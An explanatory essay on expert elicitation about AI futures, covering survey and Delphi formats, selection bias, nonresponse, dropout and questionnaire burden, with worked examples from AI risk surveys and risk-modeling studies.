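# Expert elicitation on AI futures: selection bias, fatigue, dropout and unfinished results

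## What a structured elicitation is and where people and answers are lost

Structured expert elicitation means collecting judgments from chosen experts by a fixed procedure, so that others can check and repeat the steps. Risk analysts have long used it in fields such as nuclear safety, where the worst accidents are too rare to provide statistics. It also has a history in AI. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) traces the oldest survey on human-level AI to a lecture series at University College London in 1972. Governments and research groups now ask experts how fast AI will develop, what harm it may do and who should prevent it.

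The panel is the group of experts who take part in an elicitation. The deliverable is what the organisers promised to produce, such as a table of estimates, a roadmap or a set of scenarios. Some of the experts invited decline, and others skip questions or leave before the deliverable is finished, so the result reflects the views of those who remained.

### Why AI futures go to experts

Researchers turn to experts mainly because data on harm from AI are scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts because analysts can link few recorded harms directly to AI systems. The existing data are often the wrong kind, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts. Public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played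 a part, even where other sources confirm that it did. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, indicate that a capability exists but do not measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow.

Many of the questions also have long horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. It may be decades before anyone can score such a forecast. And the questions span different fields. Murray and colleagues split the risk from one type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a success. Few people know enough about both AI models and criminal groups to estimate all four.

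People disagree about how far to trust the answers. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on, so elicitation cannot fully replace the evidence it is meant to stand in for. They also see the growing use of experts as partly a way to make up for weak tests of AI systems. In the *FAQ* on its survey methods, AI Impacts argues that asking is still worthwhile because policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That seems right, but it depends on knowing whose guesses they are.

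### The main formats

The simplest format is the one-off survey, in which researchers send many experts a questionnaire and each expert answers it once, alone. AI Impacts, a research group, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six AI venues, offered payment, and received 2,778 responses. The results are reported as summary figures, the best-known being a median probability of 5% (10% on one wording) that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad.

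In a Delphi study, experts answer an anonymous questionnaire over several rounds, and before each new round the organisers show them the group's earlier answers. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. Anonymity keeps prominent or forceful people from dominating. It also lets panellists change their minds without admitting it in public, according to *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine* (Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues, 2020). A large recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which took 272 experts through three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 AI risks. For each risk they knew about, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic ones. In the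 second and third rounds they saw other people's reasons and histograms of the panel's ratings, and could revise their own. The study produced a ranking of the risks, with probabilities attached.

Delphi organisers often, but not always, hope for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a Policy Delphi with 29 European specialists in AI governance. Organisers use this variant to find the points on which experts differ most.

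The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has two rounds: experts estimate alone, discuss, then estimate again. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, then guide the experts through an online workshop, after which each expert gives final numbers separately. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking rather than produce consensus, and the researchers then combine the estimates mathematically. The result is a set of numbers with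 ranges for a risk model. The response burden, meaning the time and effort that an elicitation requires of each expert, can be heavy. For one model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, every expert has to give 50 of these four-number estimates, with written reasons.

A forecasting tournament adds rewards for performance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts moved through four stages over four months. The organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons, so this kind of tournament produces arguments as well as probabilities. Accuracy is hard to reward on distant questions, because the outcomes won't be known until long after the tournament ends.

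In a scenario or roadmapping workshop, experts work together on a diagram or document, which someone usually has to finish after they have gone home. Gruetzemacher divides roadmapping into a preliminary phase, the construction of the map and a follow-up, with the workshop usually in the middle phase. Scenario methods vary more. In one, scenario network mapping, participants typically produce several hundred possible scenarios, cut them to between 30 and 50, and link these into a map of paths to the future. Gruetzemacher cites a recommendation to hold four half-day sessions with 20 experts for this. The organisers of a 2009 workshop on human-level AI were disappointed not to get a straightforward roadmap. Jackson and colleagues aimed for a list of open questions and a research agenda, which a group can complete without agreeing on the answers.

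### The chain of losses

Whatever the format, organisers identify people who count as experts and invite some of them. Some accept, and most of those answer at least some questions. If there is another round, part of the panel returns for it. Finally, someone turns the panel's responses into the deliverable.

People are first lost at selection, because only those on the invitation list can answer. Selection bias is the error that arises when participants differ from the group they are supposed to represent. For instance, a list of conference authors leaves out engineers who build AI systems but never publish. Nonresponse, when an invited expert does not take part, can cause the same error even if the list is good.

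Experts who have started may skip a question, leaving it blank while answering others. In the Policy Delphi on European governance, each question had 21 or 22 answers in the end. Experts may also leave a question blank because the organisers' instructions call for it. Saeri and colleagues told panellists to rate only risks within their own expertise, so each result drew on answers from between 34 and 163 people.

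Attrition is the loss of experts who took part at first and then stopped. Fatigue is a common cause, and it can also distort the answers of experts who stay. Veugelers and colleagues warn that as rounds multiply, tired panellists may move towards the average just to close a topic. Counting attendance will not reveal this. An exercise can also end with an unfinished deliverable even if every panellist stays.

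Three recent elicitations have enough published data to compare early and late losses of people and answers. One is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that asked machine-learning authors whether AI could have experiences of its own.

| Exercise | Approached | Took part | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | about 20,000 | 2,778 (about 15%) | about 95% of those who started |
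| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 survey | about 9,400 | 582 (6.2%) | 502 (86.3%) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 Delphi | 826 through tracked channels | 163 of these (20%) | 214 of the full panel of 272 (79%) |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the 6.2% includes anyone who completed the first question, while the 20% counts only people who completed the survey. AI Impacts lost more than 17,000 people before their first answer and roughly 140 afterwards. The early losses are also harder to study, because a person who never replied has left no opinions to compare with anyone else's. Saeri and colleagues could not calculate a response rate for two of their four recruitment channels, a public self-nomination form and outreach through professional networks.

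### Three kinds of missing data

A large loss need not distort a result, and a small one can. For a simple average the relation is exact:

error in the observed average = share missing × (average of those who answered − average the missing would have given)

Suppose the experts who answered put the chance of some catastrophe at 10% on average, and the missing experts would have said 6%. If 85% of the experts are missing, the observed average is 3.4 percentage points too high. If 5% are missing, it is 0.2 points too high. Researchers usually know what share of the experts is missing, but not how much their answers would have differed from the others. What researchers can assume about that difference depends on why the answers are missing.

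Some answers are "missing completely at random", which means that the probability of a gap is unrelated to the expert's characteristics or opinions. AI Impacts creates such gaps on purpose to fit more questions into one survey, showing most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it, so some readers were wrong to attribute the low counts to mass skipping. Random gaps make the observed average less precise, but they are the only kind of missing data that leaves it unbiased without adjustment.

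Other answers are missing in a pattern that characteristics on record fully explain. The technical name for this is "missing at random", which is unhelpful because the gaps are not random in the ordinary sense. In the 2023 survey, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women were around one in ten of the people approached, so they made up roughly 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. If their average answer to a question were ten points below the men's, the overall average would be about a third of a point too high. Giving each woman's answer more weight would remove that error, provided that the women who replied think like the women who did not.

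The third possibility is that an answer is missing because of what it would have been ("missing not at random"). AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who declined its survey for reasons connected with their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of those who did not respond, though AI Impacts thinks this figure is unlikely. When people leave partway through for reasons related to what they believe, their departure shifts the group result, which is called informative dropout. Researchers cannot measure the size of this shift from the collected answers alone, because the answers these people would have given are missing.

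Real gaps do not always fit into one class. The Delphi panellists who rated only their own fields left blanks that their declared expertise explains, but those blanks may still bias the results. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially worried about the risks they work on. If so, the missing ratings would have been lower than the recorded ones, and we could not tell how much lower just from knowing each panellist's expertise.

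### A small pool and a moving subject

Many experts can answer general questions about AI, as the 20,000 invitations show, but far fewer can answer questions that need a second specialism. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful risk estimates require both deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity and a good grasp of AI development, and that people with both are very rare. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot survey on the automation of AI research that had 8 domain experts and 10 superforecasters, so losing one domain expert would remove an eighth of that group's evidence.

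*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* shares four of its eleven authors with the 272-person Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's authors also served on its panel. One of the four shared authors, Malcolm Murray, also designs elicitations for others to answer.

Even the larger pool of conference authors gets frequent requests. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated a 2016 survey, and both went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, and AI Impacts surveyed again in 2023 and 2024. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed authors from an overlapping set of conferences in May 2024. It is hard to say whether these requests have made people less willing to respond. The response rate for the AI Impacts survey was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023, which is consistent with fatigue, but the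 invitation list had grown from two venues to six by then, and longer lists tend to bring lower response rates anyway.

The facts can also change while an AI questionnaire is open, a problem that a medical panel on, say, hospital standards mostly avoids. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one wave of its regular expert panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who answered in the last three days could therefore draw on evidence that was unavailable to those who answered in April.

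In a study with several rounds, this makes a change in the group's answer hard to interpret. Panel members may have learned from one another's arguments or from the news. Or the change may be a composition effect, where the answer shifts because different people are answering, not because anyone changed their mind. A study can rule this out by comparing the forecasts of people who completed both rounds, if enough of them did. The institute did this with the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both its first and eighth waves.

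Because elicitation depends on experts' goodwill, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) advised researchers with no experience of it not to attempt it with AI experts. They gave this warning in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda drawn from a small Delphi study, citing "the risk of fatigue and future nonparticipation". They considered the risk serious because few experts are available and later forecasts are likely to depend on them. The warning rests on judgment, as they gave no count of experts who had refused a later study after a bad experience. They recommended seeking guidance from people who had already elicited AI forecasts from experts, and proposed that several experiments on method use PhD students in AI instead of experts.

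## Choosing and inviting the panel

Before sending invitations, organisers have to decide whose views the panel should represent. They can easily make this choice by default, by using whatever list of names is at hand.

### Whose views the panel represents

Groups that could all be considered experts on the future of AI give quite different answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert and 4.75% for the median specialist in existential risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) lists these results next to its own. The groups were small, and the 95% interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%, but the superforecasters were clearly at the low end.

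Forecasters sometimes expect more from AI than experts do. In its 2026 survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So shifting all of a panel's answers in one direction cannot correct for having chosen the wrong people.

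Opinions also differ by profession among technical people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. With the same opinions in each group, a panel split evenly between safety researchers and industry staff would have averaged 2.57, on the side of disagreement.

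Organisers of a medical panel can start from a register of licensed specialists. AI has no such register, so organisers who draw up their own list must judge which knowledge counts. People who publish machine-learning papers know the technology, but as Grace and colleagues point out, they may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Safety researchers have studied the arguments about catastrophe, but many presumably chose the work because they were already worried. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew such concepts well but were less familiar with the harder machine-learning ones. Policy staff are better placed than either group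 to judge what a regulator would do.

The best choice therefore depends on the question, and a study that asks several kinds of question may need several populations. A written definition helps readers see which population the organisers chose. Saeri and colleagues required participants to have two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to AI governance and risk. But nobody knows how many people meet that standard, so the share who took part is unknown.

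### Where the names come from

Organisers invite people from a list called the sampling frame. Published author lists are the most transparent kind, because anyone can rebuild them and the organisers know exactly who did not reply. Among machine-learning authors, the choice of conference seems to matter little. When AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six in 2023, respondents from the added venues differed from the others by about three months in their forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. However, adding conferences still leaves out engineers who never publish.

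Organisers who recruit through personal networks can reach people who are not on any list, and acquaintances are more likely to say yes, but they also tend to resemble the organiser. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, had 53 respondents, fewer than planned. According to its report, machine-learning academics may have pulled the results towards topics popular in their own field, and the organisers' network may have biased the sample. Some recipients may also have forwarded the link to people the organisers never approached, which the organisers could not check because the survey was anonymous.

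In referral, or snowball, sampling, participants nominate colleagues. This is useful in a small specialism where insiders know who does the work, but people nominate those they know and respect, so a panel can quickly fill with like-minded experts. Open self-nomination is the cheapest channel and probably the riskiest. Saeri and colleagues, who used all four channels, caution that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

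*Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study on a related subject, asked survey respondents whether they would join a panel that combined people with AI. The likely joiners had a more positive attitude to AI than the unlikely ones (3.63 against 3.13 on average), were more often men and leaned further to the political right. Education made no difference. These were stated intentions, and the respondents were not AI experts, but the result suggests that willingness to take part in something about AI is related to opinions about AI, and that selection bias need not favour people who are worried about it.

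The effect of the recruitment channel is hard to isolate because organisers tend to reach each profession in a different way. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of the people he emailed were NeurIPS authors, but most of his safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship with which he was affiliated. There were about ten of them at most. Some of the difference between safety researchers and academics in his results may therefore be a difference between people from that fellowship and everyone else.

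### What nonresponse does to an average

The formula for the error in a simple average, given earlier, follows from splitting the invited experts into those who respond and those who do not. Let *m* be the share who do not respond, *R* the average answer of the respondents, and *N* the average that the nonrespondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is:

true average = (1 − *m*) × *R* + *m* × *N*

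The organisers see only *R*. Subtracting the true average from it gives the bias:

bias = *R* − (1 − *m*) × *R* − *m* × *N* = *m* × (*R* − *N*)

The bias is the share of invited experts who don't respond multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' average answers, so it is zero if either is zero. If only 10% of invited experts answer a survey on the chance of some catastrophe, but respondents and nonrespondents would both average 8%, the bias is 0.9 × 0, or zero. A survey with a high response rate, such as 70%, can still be biased. If the respondents average 20% and the others would have averaged 5%, the bias is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 percentage points. The survey reports 20%, when the average across all invited experts would have been 15.5%.

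The formula also shows that a modest improvement in the response rate may reduce the bias very little. Going from 10% to 20% lowers *m* from 0.9 to 0.8, so if the gap between the two groups stays the same, the bias falls by only a ninth. Inviting more people from the same list reduces random error but not bias, so a very large survey can produce a precise but biased estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to people who were never on the list. Suppose 40% of the people who build AI systems do not publish, and their average answer would be five points lower than that of those who do. Even if every published author replied, the survey average would be two points higher than the average for all builders.

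### Four groups in one early survey

In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) pooled answers from four groups that responded at different rates. In 2012 and 2013 they questioned people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effect would be.

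| Group | Responded | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI meetings | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two most responsive groups attended, and they attribute the differences in response rate to this. People from the AGI meetings made up 20% of those invited but 42% of the respondents. The overall median year, 2040, is the same as the AGI group's median, and no other group had a median earlier than 2048. If all four groups had responded at the same rate, the pooled probability of an extremely bad outcome would have been about 12% instead of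 18%, assuming the respondents in each group were representative of it.

The groups also disagreed about how AI would arrive. In the AGI group, 46% thought whole brain emulation (simulating an entire brain on a computer) might contribute most, while none of the most-cited authors did.

Müller and Bostrom knew that sceptics might stay away, so their invitation asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise futile. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the first conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The researchers then picked 28 nonrespondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average, and the results for the third were mixed. The researchers rightly say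 that this sample is too small for confident judgment, but add that they found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates. This is weak reassurance, given Dreyfus's reply and the 25 people who still did not answer.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The team behind the AI Impacts surveys used the same kind of list throughout and put much more effort into reducing nonresponse. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 92% of the authors they had listed. About 1,600 messages bounced, and the 15% response rate excludes them. The team sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. It also tested payment on two random groups, each with 5% of the addresses, offering one group $50 for a survey that takes about 16 minutes and the other nothing. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to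 everyone.

To keep people from deciding whether to take part based on their opinions, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also included names, affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more. Besides those who responded, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry staff were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. For most of these groups, the imbalance seems to have made little difference to the results. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia,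 and highly cited authors gave similar answers to everyone else on extremely bad outcomes. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe, and expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier, so a survey with more of them would have produced more alarming results.

This kind of check covers only what is on public record, so it cannot show whether, among academics of the same age and region, the worried ones replied more often. The main criticism of the surveys is that they did, and AI Impacts has answered it at length. It admits that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, since a handful wrote to make sure their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. When AI Impacts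 looked only at people who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", the median probability they gave for extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%.

That is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline figure. Prior thought does go with somewhat higher answers, though, with a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot. (Grace and colleagues also print a much larger gap: 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. This is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% that they report elsewhere for the people who had thought more.)

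The reply is less convincing about people like Dreyfus, who have thought about the subject and consider the questions misguided. AI Impacts has little information on them. Its rough figure of 10% for such refusals comes from an informal poll that drew only 12 replies from the tens of thousands of people AI Impacts had written to in 2024. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

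Another criticism is that a 15% response rate is too low. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The 15% rate was therefore normal, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased. The formula is a better guide to how large the bias could be. Respondents put the average probability of an extremely bad outcome at 9%. For the true average to be half that, the people who did not respond would have had to average about 3.7%, which is a large but conceivable difference.

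Critics have also suspected that the organisers' ties to the AI safety community attract sympathetic respondents. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different logos on its invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about extinction. The response rates were all around 8% or 9% before further reminders. AI Impacts itself describes the test as informal, and different kinds of people may have responded to each logo despite the similar rates, since a logo could attract some people and repel as many others.

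Such disputes are hard to settle by comparing response rates, as a rival survey shows. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam reports the team's answer in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts objects that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, did not make clear how the team had chosen its population, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The last two objections seem stronger than the first. In the formula, a 4% response rate means *m* = 0.96 and a 15% rate means *m* = 0.85, so either survey could be badly wrong if its nonrespondents were different enough. The two results may not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still not feel concerned.

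In late 2025, when AI Impacts published these replies, it still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon".

### Who comes to the room

Selection bias is likely to be worse for workshops than for surveys, because attending a workshop takes more time than filling in a form. The four half-day sessions recommended for scenario network mapping would take about 16 hours, or 60 times as long as the AI Impacts survey, before any travel. Highly cited authors were under-represented even in a paid survey that they could complete at their desks. Organisers of a workshop in another city can expect to lose more of them, along with people who have young children, no travel budget or trouble getting a visa.

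AI companies may keep their staff from joining a panel. Staff know things about unreleased systems that would be valuable to the panel, which gives their employers good reason to object. An employee who does come may avoid the most informative subjects, particularly with competitors at the table. Industry staff were less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. Nobody has shown that secrecy was the reason, but it would be a bigger obstacle in a meeting where people speak under their own names.

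A conference's topic and host also affect who attends. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results of a live poll held at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research. Of 123 participants, 41% thought it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, other researchers polled 21 participants at a conference on AGI, who gave 2045 as the date for a 50% chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differed, but neither their wording nor three years of progress is likely to explain so wide a gap.

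*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Among those 89, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band before the talk. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to self-selection, but also to the two years between the surveys and to their own wording, which told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

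They also asked, in the same words as other surveys, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of these attendees agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Few of the attendees were undergraduates, and opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but much of the difference must come from who the event's title attracted. Attendees' prior knowledge of the subject was unrelated to their estimates before the talk, so a screening question about expertise would not have revealed this selection bias.

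This was a public lecture, and nobody presented the audience as an expert panel. Invited gatherings can be harder to interpret, because the guests have impressive job titles and the reader cannot see who turned down the invitation. For *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, polled about 100 invited luncheon guests on how they felt about the future of AI. ITU called the poll informal and said it aimed to capture the participants' mood. Such a poll can't do much more than that.

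### Remedies and what they cost

Organisers can set quotas, reserving a number of places for each profession, region or type of employer. This prevents the most eager group from dominating the panel, as the AGI group did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Quotas require more invitations and can delay the study. If industry staff accept at about two-thirds of the usual rate, as the AI Impacts figures imply, each industry place needs one and a half times as many invitations. Quotas also don't correct for self-selection within each group, so ten industry engineers who volunteered for a workshop on catastrophic risk still may not think like their colleagues.

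Using several sampling frames makes the result depend less on the gaps in any one list. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, as well as the general public. Organisers have to build and clean each list and deal with people who appear on more than one. Müller and Bostrom wrote to such people once and counted their answer in every group they belonged to. Using several lists helps most when organisers report each group's results separately, because a pooled average depends on how many people each group supplied. Organisers can partly correct for this later by reweighting if they recorded which list each person came from.

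Paying respondents works, but it is expensive. Paying $50 to each of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey would cost about $139,000. One alternative is to invite a random sample of 4,000 and offer them $100 each. That would cost less if no more than about a third accepted, and a 30% response rate would still produce 1,200 answers. AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. A bigger payment may do little to recruit well-paid industry staff, for whom an employer's permission could matter more.

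The invitation should be short and say truthfully how long the task takes. Leaving out the exact topic makes it harder for people to select themselves by opinion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* did this, telling researchers only that the survey was related to AI. This is impractical for a workshop, because experts will not travel without knowing what they will discuss. The organisers must then accept some self-selection and try to measure it, for instance by asking everyone they invite, including those who decline, one quick question about their views.

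Reminders and personal follow-up take staff time and use up goodwill. In 2022, repeated reminders raised the AI Impacts response rate from 8% or 9% to 17%. Müller and Bostrom's 28 personal emails brought in only three people, but all the recipients had already ignored two reminders. A personal approach is probably more useful at the start, before the expert has decided whether to take part, and for people whose absence would leave a gap in the panel.

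### How many invitations to send

Suppose an organiser wants 50 experts to finish a Delphi study. At the acceptance and retention rates that Saeri and colleagues reported, 20% and 79%, the number of invitations needed is:

50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.79) ≈ 317

The acceptance rate is the hardest part to predict, and the answer is very sensitive to it. This table keeps retention at 79% and uses acceptance rates from different exercises.

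| Source of the acceptance rate | Rate | Invitations for 50 finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, small Delphi study | 47% | 136 |
| Saeri and colleagues, large Delphi study | 20% | 317 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 15% | 422 |
| Field, 2025 survey | 10% | 633 |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 survey | 6.2% | 1,021 |

The lower three rates come from surveys that required only one sitting, so a Delphi study of the same people could have an even lower rate. A pilot of perhaps 50 invitations gives the organisers a rough idea of the rate before they decide how many people to invite.

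Even if the rates are right, 317 invitations produce 50 finishers only on average, so there is nearly an even chance of falling short. If each expert decides independently, the organisers need about 390 invitations to be 95% sure of reaching 50. If they set quotas, they need to repeat the calculation for each group, where chance matters more because the numbers are smaller.

Sometimes there are not enough people to invite. If only 150 experts understand both AI and the relevant branch of biology, inviting all of them at these rates would give about 24 finishers. To get 50, the organisers would need 42% to accept, roughly the rate Gruetzemacher and colleagues achieved with a few hand-picked experts and a questionnaire of four open questions.

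## Deciding how much to ask

Elicitations that feed a risk model include far more than four questions. Organisers can easily underestimate the load because the number of answers grows by multiplication.

### How the burden multiplies

The ransomware model mentioned earlier, in which each expert makes 50 judgments, comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. The model has ten risk factors, such as the number of criminal groups or the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. For each factor there are five levels of AI capability, and each level corresponds to a benchmark task. The expert imagines that this task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and estimates the factor for attackers who have that model. With four numbers per judgment, one round requires:

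10 factors × 5 levels × 4 numbers = 200 numbers, plus 50 written reasons

After a discussion, the experts go through all of it again, which makes up to 400 numbers over two rounds.

Suppose an expert makes 50 judgments. For each one, the expert needs 20 minutes to read the task description, think about how the model would help an attacker, choose four numbers and write the reason, then another 10 minutes to reconsider in the second round. The first round takes 16 hours and 40 minutes and the second takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, for a total of 25 hours, excluding the discussion. At 10 and 5 minutes per judgment, the total is 12 and a half hours. Murray and colleagues put the commitment at up to a month of part-time work per expert for one model. That fits the higher figure better, since 25 hours over four weeks is about six hours a week.

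SaferAI has nine of these models. If they were all the same size and the same experts worked on every one, each expert would face 450 judgments per round and about 225 hours of work. In practice, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one model, and SaferAI used simulated experts for the rest. Money is also an obstacle. An earlier SaferAI workshop offered $200 for two hours, and at that rate nine experts working 25 hours each would cost $22,500 per model.

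Small additions to the design can greatly increase the number of judgments experts have to make. SaferAI ties each factor to a single benchmark, although two might describe an AI model's abilities better. With five levels on each of two benchmarks, each factor would have 25 combinations, and the 50 judgments would become 250.

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine (21%) agreed to take part, and all nine gave estimates in both rounds. The acceptance rate is close to Saeri and colleagues' 20%, so a heavy workload does not necessarily put more people off. But SaferAI looked for people with a track record in the field or experience of similar studies, and those who agree to weeks of this work are unlikely to be typical of cybersecurity experts.

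To save effort, SaferAI did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. Each omitted step saves five judgments, and AI could raise its probability by at most 15 percentage points. But the errors from omitting several steps can add up, because the model multiplies the steps' probabilities together. Three steps at 85% have a joint probability of 0.85³, or about 61%. If AI made all three certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise by 63% in relative terms, and a model that kept them at 85% would leave out this increase.

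Organisers can also ask fewer but broader questions. An attacker may move between computers several times inside a network, but SaferAI asks for a single probability covering all of these moves. The expert has to imagine how many there will be and whether each success makes the next one easier. SaferAI's researchers admit that this makes the task harder and may lower the quality of the estimates, so the number of questions is only a rough measure of response burden. Murray and colleagues note that narrow questions are easier to answer one at a time, but that experts may picture different ways of carrying out the attack, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

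### Longer questionnaires and response rates

Most of the evidence on the length of Delphi questionnaires comes from health research. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, compared 31 Delphi studies that had chosen which outcomes clinical trials should measure. Their second voting rounds had between 8 and 148 items. The estimated response rate fell by 1.4 percentage points for every ten extra items (95% interval 0.3 to 2.5) and by 0.8 points for every ten extra panel members (0.1 to 1.5).

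These effects are modest. Going from 50 items to 100 would lower the response rate by about seven points, or three or four more people lost from a panel of 50. There were also big exceptions. One study with 148 items had a response rate of 86%, while another with nine items had a rate of only 52%.

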